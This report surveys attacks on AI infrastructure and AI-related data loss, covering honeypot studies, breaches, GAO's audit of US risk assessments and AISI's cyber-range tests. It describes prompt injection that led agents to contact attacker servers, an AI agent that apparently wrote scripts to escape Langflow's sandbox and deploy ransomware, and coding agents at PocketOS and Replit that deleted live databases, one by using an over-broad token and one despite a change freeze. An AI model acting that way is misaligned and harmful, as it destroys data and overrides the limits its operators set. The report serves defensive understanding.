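A honeypot is a decoy system that records what attackers do. It has no real users, so almost any activity on it is suspicious. For *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz watched honeypots that ran common AI software, including LiteLLM, a gateway that can hold the access keys for several AI providers.

One flaw in LiteLLM let attackers in with any access token, even a single letter. Another let visitors run any command through a feature for testing connections to outside tools. Attackers used it to run a command that downloaded a cryptocurrency mining program and then returned a normal reply, so the connection test appeared to have succeeded.

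Some attackers used prompt injection, sending AI agents prompts designed to make the agents run a command that contacted a server the attackers controlled. The attackers could not see the agent's reply, but they knew the command had run when their server received a message. Wiz did not capture the prompts and inferred their likely wording from the commands. Successful attacks ended with mining software on the decoy. These were real attacks rather than a demonstration by researchers like EchoLeak, but the attackers wanted computing power, not documents.

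Other attackers searched specifically for AI credentials. On LiteLLM, they read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory because the key was not stored in a file. They also checked which model the gateway was using, perhaps to decide whether its keys were worth stealing. Wiz does not say how many attacks there were or which industries, if any, its decoys imitated.

Pillar Security, which sells AI security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. According to the news site Techzine, one group searched for exposed AI systems, a second checked which of them worked, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. Attackers used public search engines that list internet-connected devices and began their attempts within hours of a system appearing in the results.

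A large number of sessions can come from a few attackers. A post on the security blog mbgsec describes decoys run by the company GreyNoise, on which two internet addresses generated more than 80,000 sessions in eleven days while methodically testing at least 73 model endpoints.

Decoys can also measure how quickly thieves use what they steal. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake AWS credentials in files where developers often store real ones. Over six days in August and September 2026, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 52 or 53 sets of credentials (the post gives both figures). The machines posed as web crawlers from well-known AI companies, such as xAI's GrokBot. They looked for the configuration files of AI coding tools as well as ordinary cloud passwords.

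In two of the thefts, the thief tried to use a credential about ten seconds after taking it. The attempts failed because the fake credentials had no permissions. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes another test, in which six separate groups of attackers took planted AWS keys over five days in May. They tried most of the keys in less than 90 seconds. Changing keys every night would be far too slow to stop such a thief.

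The number of stolen credentials is much less informative than the speed. Each request for the right file on hrbrmstr's decoys returned a new set of credentials, so the total depended on how often the thieves requested it and does not show how often real companies lose keys.

### Free computing or data

What attackers do after getting in offers some evidence of what they want.

| What the attackers did | Who recorded it | Probable aim |
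|---|---|---|
| Installed cryptocurrency-mining software | Wiz | Free computing |
| Sold discounted access to AI models | Pillar Security | Free computing for resale |
| Tried stolen keys on Amazon's cheapest text model | hrbrmstr | Free computing, or a test before selling the keys |
| Checked how many emails the stolen account could send | hrbrmstr | Sending spam |
| Searched cloud storage and password stores | Dragos | Data or further access |
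| Probed servers that connect AI models to tools | Pillar Security | Access to internal systems |

Attackers who want free computing have no particular reason to target a water utility. Cryptocurrency mining software on the utility's server would raise its bills and slow its AI assistant, but would not steal its diagrams. Selling access to the utility's AI models would have similar effects, unless the buyer could also see the utility's prompts or documents.

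The last row of the table describes a more worrying campaign to map Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. These servers connect AI models to files, databases and other tools, so an exposed one could lead directly to an operator's documents. By the end of January, attempts to map them made up 60% of the attack traffic on Pillar Security's decoys. Pillar attributes these attempts to a different attacker from the resale operation, with different objectives. Mapping a server is only preparation, and the decoys held no real company's data.

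Attackers can use the same weakness for both aims. They used the flaw in LiteLLM's connection test to install mining software on Wiz's decoys, but a ransomware group could use it on an operator's server to lock the operator out of its data. Wiz cites outside researchers who linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks that combined this flaw with another. Microsoft (2026) similarly found that attackers of AI systems sought credentials, lasting access and money from stolen computing power. Some of the targeted systems held connection details for databases.

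Sean Malone, chief information security officer at the security company BeyondTrust, doubts that such attacks are new. Commenting on a case of cryptocurrency mining on an AI gateway, he told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the same pattern had been common in cloud computing since at least 2018. He considers the gateway important because it concentrates credentials and permissions in one place. The decoy studies mostly support his view. Many of the attackers would have mined cryptocurrency on any badly protected server, but a gateway also gave them keys to other services.

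Decoys attract people who search the whole internet for easy targets, so they are much less suited to finding someone who wants a particular utility's data. A saboteur interested in station 17 would be more likely to email the utility's engineers or steal a login from its vendor, and would have no reason to visit an anonymous server. Finding few such attackers on decoys is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

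Few of the systems in these studies are known to belong to infrastructure operators. The decoys belonged to researchers, and the scans mostly counted servers without establishing whose data was on them. Dragos tested services that an operator might use, but the breached providers' customers are not publicly known. To find out whether its own prompts had leaked, a utility would have to ask its suppliers which providers had handled them.

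## Reported incidents of exposed, stolen or destroyed data

Breach notices, government reports and press stories describe data losses at real organisations rather than on researchers' decoys. Nine incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Some happened at hospitals, energy companies or a government agency, and others at suppliers that infrastructure operators might use.

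Headlines about AI and data breaches often leave the AI system's role in the loss unclear. The system was the target if the lost data was its own, such as its model, training data, prompts or logs. It was the route if the data was elsewhere but was lost through the system's access or through someone's use of the system. Otherwise AI was incidental, even if the victim sells it. The same categories apply to accidents, although "target" then means only that the AI system's own data was lost.

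| Incident | Cause | AI system's part | Data affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Attack | Route | Customer records and passwords at up to 700 or more organisations |
| CISA, summer 2025 | Staff upload | Route | Government contracting documents |
| Polish energy companies, December 2025 | Attack | Incidental | Controllers and computers at 30 or more wind and solar farms; data at a heat and power plant |
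| Xsolis, January 2026 | Attack | Incidental, on the public evidence | Medical and identity records of 1.4 million people |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Attack | Route | Passwords and keys; number of victims unknown |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Accident | Route | A live database and its backups |
| Langflow server, July 2026 | Attack | Target | Models and training data; no named victim |
| Johns Hopkins Bayview, autumn 2026 | Staff upload | Route | Records of 3,182 patients |
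| 302.ai, October 2026 | Probably an accident | Target | 17.6 million files, including chat logs |

### Access tokens stolen from a chatbot supplier

Salesloft, a sales-software company, owns Drift, which powers AI chatbots on corporate websites. Many Drift customers had connected it to Salesforce, an online service for storing customer records. The connection uses an access token, a long code that lets one program use another without a password. Anyone who steals the token gets the same access as the program.

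Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. It does not explain how the attackers got the tokens. The attackers first counted the records of each kind in an account, then requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query. Afterwards they searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys, which Google believes were their main aim.

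An operator could have lost data this way without using Drift. Suppose the company that supplies a water utility's pumps had a Drift chatbot on its website, and one of the utility's engineers had sent the supplier a support request containing a network diagram and a remote-access password. The request would have been in the supplier's Salesforce account, where the attackers were looking for such passwords.

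Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost useful data is probably lower, because this is a count of organisations the attackers could have reached.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), did not mention the token theft. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August. Cancelling a token stops further copying, but a password in a stolen support request works until its owner changes it, and many owners had no reason to do so before Google's disclosure. On 28 August Google added that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

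The chatbot was involved only because the attackers used its tokens, and any other product with the same access could have exposed the same records. The attackers did not have to trick the chatbot's language model, so protection against prompt injection would have made no difference.

### A malicious version of an AI package

LiteLLM is the gateway software that attackers also probed on Wiz's decoys. Developers usually install it from PyPI, a public library of Python software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two altered versions there on 24 March 2026, both containing a program for stealing credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that the malware could also spread to other machines in a cluster and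 install lasting backdoors.

If the supplier of the utility's office assistant had installed the new version that day, the attackers could have taken the keys in the supplier's gateway without contacting the utility. They might have used those keys to reach the documents the assistant searches.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, reported the malware after it badly disrupted his own computer. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. PyPI no longer offers either compromised version, but removing them did not protect anyone whose keys the attackers had already taken.

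LiteLLM gets more than 95 million downloads a month, or about 130,000 an hour. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of victims because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and many are set to install a specific older version. Neither report gives the number of stolen keys.

### Restricted files in public chatbots

Staff can expose data to an AI company without any attacker. In 2026 an employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a hospital in Baltimore, uploaded a spreadsheet of patient records to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The hospital discovered the upload in an internal review. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September and may have included patients' names, medical record numbers, medications and doctors'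 names.

The hospital told the employee to delete the file and the conversation, and asked the AI company to delete its copy. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reports that the hospital also notified the patients and offered them credit monitoring. Credit monitoring detects financial fraud, but the spreadsheet contained no financial account details or Social Security numbers. The more likely harm is that a list of medications reveals an illness, which credit monitoring can't detect or undo.

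Staff on an approved project may still use tools that have not been approved. On 25 May 2026, someone at Loma Linda University Health, a Californian hospital group, inadvertently uploaded a patient file to an outside AI platform during a study that an ethics board had approved. The file may have included dates of birth, record numbers and details of orthopaedic care. The hospital group asked the platform to delete the file and, two months later, posted a public notice that did not give the number of patients affected (Loma Linda University Health, 2026).

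A similar case involved CISA, the US agency that helps infrastructure operators defend themselves. Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026), which relied on four unnamed officials, reported that acting director Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. It also reported that the uploads triggered several automated security warnings. CISA said that Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use of ChatGPT. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February 2026 to ask whether the report was accurate, which documents were involved and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them.

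All three cases exposed data to an AI company, but none of the public accounts shows that anyone else read the files. The remaining risk depends on how long the company keeps its copy and whether someone breaks into its systems during that time. A user who deletes a conversation from the visible history cannot be sure that the company has deleted every copy. A utility would face the same risk if a technician pasted a network diagram into a public chatbot, and the diagram could stay useful to an attacker for 20 years.

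### Chat logs in open storage

302.ai is an aggregator, so its customers' prompts pass through its systems on their way to the model providers. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that anyone on the internet could open one of 302.ai's storage areas on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The storage area held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

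The total size overstates the amount of sensitive text, because images, video and audio made up roughly 22.3 terabytes. The chat logs, about 144,000 in number, were less than 1% of the files, but they contained users' prompts and the models' answers, some with home addresses and dates of birth. More than 26,000 compressed archives held further conversation data, including users' attachments. Users appeared to have uploaded other documents for private analysis.

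Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai.

By the test above, the AI system was the target, since the exposed prompts and answers were its own data. There may have been no attack, however, as Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental. 302.ai closed the storage after the researchers contacted it. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded the files, but this is only mildly reassuring because outside researchers do not normally have the storage owner's access logs, which would be the best evidence of who had opened the files.

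### An AI supplier breached by phishing

Xsolis, a company in Tennessee, sells software that helps hospitals and insurers review patients' care. *Healthcare AI firm Xsolis discloses breach affecting nearly 1.4 million patients*, from the news site teiss, describes the software as AI-powered and reports that an intruder had access to part of the company's systems from 20 to 22 January 2026. The intruder got in by tricking staff with a fake message (phishing) and took files. *Healthcare Vendor Xsolis Reports Breach Affecting 1.4M People* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the US health department lists 1,396,519 people as affected. The stolen data included Social Security numbers and medical records.

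Xsolis cut off the intruder when it discovered the activity, called in outside experts and later reset all users' passwords, according to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a sample letter to patients that it filed with California's attorney general. The reset suggests that the intruder may have used a stolen password, though Xsolis does not confirm this. The company said it had seen no misuse of the data and offered patients a year of identity monitoring.

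Press coverage accurately described this as a breach at an AI company, but judging from the letter, AI was incidental to the attack. The letter does not mention AI. It describes a phishing attack on a company with many patient records, and nothing in it suggests that the intruder queried a model or used an AI tool's access.

More information from Xsolis could show that the AI system was the target, if the stolen files were its models' training data or a log of what hospitals had submitted to them. Whether the AI system was the target matters more to operators choosing defences than to patients whose Social Security numbers leaked. Differential privacy or a filter on the model's answers would not have stopped someone from copying files with an employee's login.

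AI may still have contributed indirectly by putting many hospitals' records in one place, though a supplier of ordinary billing software would create the same danger.

### Ransomware written for AI systems

Ransomware usually locks documents and databases. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, a program designed to lock AI systems as well. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that ENCFORGE looks for about 180 types of file, including trained models, training data sets and the indexes that AI assistants search. The program cannot send files out, so it would lock victims out of their data but not expose it.

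The attacker entered through Langflow, a tool for building applications with language models, by exploiting a flaw that lets anyone run code on the server without logging in. CISA had listed the flaw in May 2025, more than a year earlier, as one that attackers were using. Sysdig believes that an AI agent carried out the attack, partly because the attacker corrected mistakes so quickly. When the first attempt to install the ransomware failed, the attacker wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes to get out of the isolated environment Langflow was running in.

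In an earlier attack, the agent had used the same Langflow server, an AI tool, to reach and encrypt a separate company database. It never stored the encryption key, so nobody could have unlocked the data even if the company had paid a ransom. The later attack targeted the AI system's own files.

The ransomware is real and someone intended to use it, but it is much less clear whether any organisation has lost a model to it. Clark names no victim and describes the attack without saying how many files were encrypted. The attacker returned to the same vulnerable server after Sysdig had published its first report, and Clark mentions that the agent understood text that someone had "planted" there. Both details would be consistent with the server being a decoy, though Clark doesn't call it one.

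### Wiped machines at Polish energy companies

The best-documented destruction of data at infrastructure operators in this period took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. Attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national cybersecurity team, describes the attacks as purely destructive, with no ransom demand. No AI system on the victims' side is known to have been involved.

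At each farm, the attackers entered through an internet-facing firewall that accepted a password without a second check. They then used default passwords to reach the equipment behind it. On some controllers they installed corrupted software that made the device restart endlessly, and on others they deleted every file. They also ran a wiper, a program that destroys files, on some of the computers that display the site's status. Some of these computers had a different password, which the attackers failed to guess, so they could not wipe them.

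The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely.

Attackers had access to the heating plant's network months before the wiping and had stolen sensitive information about the plant's operations. On 29 December they sent the wiper to computers across the network. Security software detected it changing files set up to reveal tampering, and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. The attackers also manually overwrote parts of the disks on at least one server.

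The wiper damaged almost every file outside a short list of system folders. It would have destroyed a sensor archive or a model file on the same machine, even though it wasn't designed to attack AI systems. The attackers also used stolen logins to copy emails and files about industrial control systems and network modernisation from cloud accounts. The water utility's office assistant searches these kinds of documents, but the attackers got them without using an assistant.

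In the Polish case, CERT Polska thinks that a language model probably wrote part of the wiper used against the manufacturing company. That part was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only about two-thirds of each file, but it was much slower than overwriting the whole file would have been. In CISA's classification this is an attack using AI, and an AI system was neither the target nor the route.

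### When a model cannot be retrained

After such an attack, a utility that has lost only the AI assistant's search index can use software to compute a new one from its manuals and diagrams. It cannot do this if it has also lost those documents.

Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical fine-tuned model at a company costs $75,000 to $500,000, which covers several training runs and the engineers' time. This figure comes from a security vendor. A small model that predicts pump failures would probably cost much less to rebuild. Restoring a backup helps, but any training or corrections since the last copy are lost.

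The vendor can't rebuild the model with money alone if the training data is lost. Suppose the utility's pumps fail 20 times a year, and the original model learned from 60 failures over three years. If an attacker destroys the readings and maintenance records, the vendor will need another three years to collect 60 new examples, because it has to wait for pumps to fail. It could borrow records from another utility, but a model trained on different pumps might miss the warning signs at station 17.

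In the meantime the utility would have to inspect its pumps on a fixed schedule, as it presumably did before it had the model. It would also have no way to check a replacement, because engineers normally test a new model on records of past failures that it has not seen. Without those records, they would have to trust the new model untested or wait until there were new failures to test it on.

Copying data makes theft easier, but it can also protect against destruction. The utility's historian and the vendor's training store both hold the readings, so an attack on the vendor alone would leave the utility with the originals. That protection fails if the historian deletes readings after a year to save space, or if one stolen login opens both systems. Clark warns that companies commonly keep a model and its training data on the same machine, where one ransomware attack would lock both.

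### Databases deleted by AI agents

AI agents have also destroyed data without an attacker. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. According to Techzine, it tried to fix the problem by itself, using an access token that PocketOS had meant for a limited purpose but that allowed far more.

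An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it by sending a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. PC Gamer reports a "happy ending" with Railway's help, which suggests that PocketOS recovered its data.

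In July 2025, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) based its report on Lemkin's social media posts. The freeze evidently did not technically prevent the agent from changing the database.

A third deletion, at the online course provider DataTalks.Club, happened while an agent was removing duplicates it had created by mistake. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Amazon's cloud service restored the database within 24 hours. The developer, Alexey Grigorev, responded by adding backups and deletion protection but did not change the agent.

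The same risk applies to any critical infrastructure operator that gives an agent permission to delete data, although these companies are not such operators and their agents were changing software rather than running pumps. If the water utility let its assistant update maintenance records with an account that could also delete them, a misunderstood request could erase the failure history the vendor's model depends on. An attacker could cause the same deletion by prompt injection, and would also have a reason to find and delete the remaining backups. In the accidents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the hosting company could help because nobody was trying to prevent recovery.

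### No public case of extracted training data

As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented public case of an attacker extracting training data from an infrastructure operator's model. In the thefts above, attackers used malware, stolen passwords or stolen tokens to copy files or records directly. This gave them exact data, whereas a model would have returned fragments that they then had to verify. Extraction is probably rare in practice for this reason.

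However, an extraction could easily go unnoticed. In the experiment on medical notes, the simulated attacker needed one prompt per patient, which could look like a clinician's ordinary request. Someone querying a stolen copy of the model would leave no trace in the operator's logs. If a patient's diagnosis later became public, investigators would struggle to tell whether it came from the model, the original notes or someone in the clinic. The lack of public cases therefore suggests that attackers usually have easier methods, but it is weak evidence that operators' models are safe.

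### Gaps in the public record

Victims and investigators often delay publication. One of the attacks in Poland shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment at a second, smaller heating plant that supplies 50,000 residents, though operators restored both before customers lost heat. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) first disclosed this attack to the public more than seven months later. The investigation alone took more than three months. Xsolis discovered its intruder in January, but the press reported the breach in June. Some victims remain anonymous, including the three AI providers whose break-ins Dragos detected.

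Health care probably appears so often because US rules require many health organisations to report exposed patient data. A water utility that lost pump readings might have no duty to tell the public, because the readings don't identify anyone. The near absence of water and transport operators from the incidents above may therefore be due more to a lack of reporting than to better safety.

Some victims cannot reconstruct what happened. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers reset every firewall to its factory settings, and investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them. The Drift attackers also tried to hide their activity by deleting their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still check which records had been taken. An organisation may have no logs at all of how its staff use AI tools. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller,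 2026) reports that health companies are adopting AI tools that their overstretched security teams cannot fully monitor. A hospital that does not record what staff upload to these tools would have missed the spreadsheet that Johns Hopkins found.

Journalists then choose which of the known cases to report, and an agent that erases a company's database in nine seconds makes a better story than a contractor who quietly copies a folder of diagrams. In the 302.ai case, Tech Times UK mentioned the sex dolls made by one affected manufacturer in its headline, but gave a sentence or two to the documents that businesses had uploaded for private analysis.

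Incident databases that draw on press reports can repeat the reports' errors and add new ones. Clark describes what ENCFORGE could do to a company and what recovery might cost. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the program "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass", which sounds like an observed result. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026) goes further and states that the attack caused significant financial and operational harm. All three accounts rely on Sysdig's research, which identified no victim. Counting them as separate confirmations, or the OECD entry as a proven loss, would overstate the evidence.

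## What risk assessments and surveys show

An operator with a limited security budget needs to know how likely each kind of data loss is and how much harm it would do. Past incidents give some idea of the harm, but too many go unreported to show how often they happen. Governments have tried to make up for this with risk assessments, in which officials list what could go wrong in a sector and judge how serious it would be.

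### The audit of 17 US assessments

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required the lead agency for each infrastructure sector to assess AI risks in that sector by 29 January 2024 and every year after that. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure. Between February and December 2024, GAO audited the assessments against six activities, which it chose from existing federal guidance and checked with outside experts. It counted an activity as fully addressed only if an assessment covered all of its elements.

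| Activity | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified mitigations (measures to reduce risk) | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Linked mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

To identify a risk fully, an agency had to describe the threat, the weakness it could exploit, the likelihood and the impact. GAO's definition of impact covers data loss, because it includes harm from the disclosure or destruction of information and from losing access to it. Most agencies described threats, weaknesses and impacts, but only one assessment gave likelihoods. GAO rated none of the 17 assessments as complete on identifying risks, so that one must have left out something else. No assessment measured both likelihood and impact,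 which together determine the level of risk.

The links between risks and mitigations were also weak. One agency wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them. GAO's examples of mitigations include testing, backup systems, kill switches and checks on where data came from. These mainly help when an AI system misbehaves, rather than when it leaks data.

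GAO did not say which findings belonged to which sector, because the assessments might contain sensitive information, but readers can work out some of this from the totals it published for each sector. The water assessment fully addressed two activities, partly addressed three and missed one. The one it missed must be the level of risk, which every assessment missed. No assessment got a partial mark for identifying mitigations, so water's three partial marks must be for its method, its risks and its links. Water was therefore one of the seven sectors that made some links. By the same reasoning, the assessment for government facilities was the one that identified neither risks nor mitigations. Readers can thus learn what GAO meant to withhold by combining its two tables, which is a small example of the aggregation problem that operators face with their own data.

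The audit measured how complete the assessments were, not whether their judgements were right. It provides no evidence that data loss is more likely in one sector than another.

### How likelihood changes a ranking

Suppose the water utility is comparing two risks. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Risk | Harm if it happens | Chance in a year | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
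| Ransomware destroys the pump history at both the utility and the vendor | $2,000,000 | 1% | $20,000 |
| An employee uploads customer records to an unapproved chatbot | $150,000 | 40% | $60,000 |

The ransomware would cost 13 times as much as the upload, so it ranks first by harm alone. But when the utility multiplies each harm by its likelihood, the upload ranks first because its average loss is three times as large.

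The order affects what the utility should buy. An offline backup that reduced the ransomware damage by 80% would save $16,000 a year on average. An approved chatbot that halved the number of uploads would save $30,000. An agency that has not estimated the level of risk cannot make this comparison. GAO names that omission as one reason agencies failed to link mitigations to risks.

To rank the two risks, the utility only needs to know whether the chance of the ransomware attack is above 3% a year, the point beyond which it has a higher average loss than the upload. A rating of "low" that covered everything from 1% to 5% would not settle this. A utility that could not survive a $2 million loss might also sensibly look beyond the average and deal with the ransomware first, even at 1%.

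### Why the agencies left likelihood out

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. According to MeriTalk, David Hinchman, the GAO director responsible for the audit, said that agencies also lacked historical data on AI risks to infrastructure and were "just starting to keep those records".

Incomplete guidance probably contributed more to the gaps in the agencies' assessments than the deadline did. Most of the agencies followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that did not call for likelihoods, levels of risk or links between mitigations and risks. Almost every assessment lacked these parts, whereas all 17 agencies' assessments included the uses of AI. DHS also did not provide guidance on risk categories until December 2023, more than a month into the 90 days. Even with a better template, however, the agencies would still have lacked data, and any percentages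 they had to enter in January 2024 would mostly have been guesses.

### A recommendation still open after two years

GAO recommended that DHS quickly correct its guidance and share it with every lead agency. In a new template issued in August 2024, DHS had already asked for links between mitigations and uses of AI and suggested percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed with the recommendation and promised further guidance, including a way to score likelihood, by 31 March 2025. The second round of assessments was due two months earlier, so the new guidance would have come too late for it.

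President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement for yearly AI assessments days before the second round was due. A 2021 statute still requires lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors. They can include AI in that work, but the statute does not require a separate AI report.

The recommendation was still open in GAO's latest update, from February 2026. DHS attributes the delay to a separate order from March 2025, not to the revocation. That order led the government to pause and review its wider infrastructure policy. DHS now expects to finish by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised. The update does not mention whether agencies completed the 2025 assessments, so the January 2024 round remains the only one with a public audit.

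### What industry groups and operators can report

The assessments reflect what officials believed about AI in each sector. DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses in them, and GAO's breakdown lists 22 for monitoring operations, 22 for improving performance, 19 for detecting events and 16 for forecasting. The figures count kinds of use, some of them only potential, so they do not measure how many operators had adopted any of them. The agencies reported that their sectors mostly used AI for work that was already partly automated.

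GAO also sent a questionnaire to the sector coordinating councils, private bodies whose members include infrastructure owners, operators and trade associations. Of 18 councils, 17 said that the lead agency had asked for their views on the risks of AI in their sector. These answers are good evidence that agencies consulted industry, but they don't measure data loss, since a council may not know what data its members' staff enter into chatbots. GAO's report gives no rates of unapproved AI use, weak access controls or AI-related breaches among operators.

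A survey of operators would miss breaches that the victims had not noticed, such as the three that Dragos found at AI providers. It would also undercount unapproved tools, because a security manager can count only those that someone has found. An anonymous survey of employees might measure uploads more accurately, but employees would know even less than security managers about intruders.

The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of respondent. A company that lost customer records through the stolen Drift tokens could answer either yes or no to "Has your organisation had an AI-related breach?", because the chatbot was only the route to the records. Two surveys could therefore report very different rates from identical events. Surveys would be more useful if they asked what data was lost and how the attacker reached it, and reported results separately for infrastructure operators,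 their suppliers and other organisations.

### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given weakness. An operator planning a budget needs something broader, the chance that a loss happens in a year. For a single threat, that is roughly

chance of a loss = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

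The chance that someone attempts an attack and the chance that it succeeds call for different evidence. Laboratory tests and hired attackers can measure the chance of success, at least for one system at the time of the test. The chance of an attempt depends on what criminals and hostile governments want, which can change when a new tool makes an attack cheaper.

A short period without reported thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 utilities have each run an AI assistant for two years and none has reported a stolen diagram. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate over those 200 utility-years could still be as high as 1.5% a year (3 divided by 200). If utilities notice only one theft in five, it could be as high as 7.5%.

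The rule also assumes that thefts at different utilities are independent. If all 100 utilities rent the assistant from one supplier, a single break-in could expose every one of them, and two years without a theft would be closer to two independent observations than to 200. Insurers can estimate the rate of house fires because there are many houses and most burn separately. Operators that share a handful of AI suppliers have far fewer independent cases to estimate from.

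Finally, the rate can change during the measurement period. Two years of records cover only attacks from those years, when attackers may have had much weaker AI models than they have now.

### British estimates in a single month

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes likelihoods in words. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, judges that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but unlikely to change their basic goals. On the standard scale used by British intelligence analysts, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%. A separate NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, projects the threat to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources.

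The NCSC's access to secret intelligence may give it a better view of attackers' intentions than the US agencies had. But an operator cannot convert the NCSC's estimate of an 80 to 90% chance that attackers will become faster into a chance of losing its own network diagrams. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but that forecast is not a rate for any one operator either.

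The agency's public statements also changed quickly. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. He attributed the risk to AI's ability to find long-tolerated weaknesses at great scale, rather than to new kinds of attack invented by AI. The evidence was a surge in software fixes, including more than a thousand in one month for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

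Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The most prominent such tool was ARTEX, which Dragos saw in use after the largest of the three break-ins.

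One statement concerns the exploitation of newly found flaws and the other concerns attacks that use AI, so they do not quite contradict each other. The NCSC gave no number for the rise. It stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which suggests that AI had increased the number and pace of attempts more than it had changed what an operator needs to defend. Even so, an operator who wrote "no increase observed" in a risk assessment at the start of November would have had to revise it before the end of the month.

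### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how likely an attack is to succeed. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, represents the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route, and security specialists had reviewed its design.

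AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed. The table combines the success counts with the median times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
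| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

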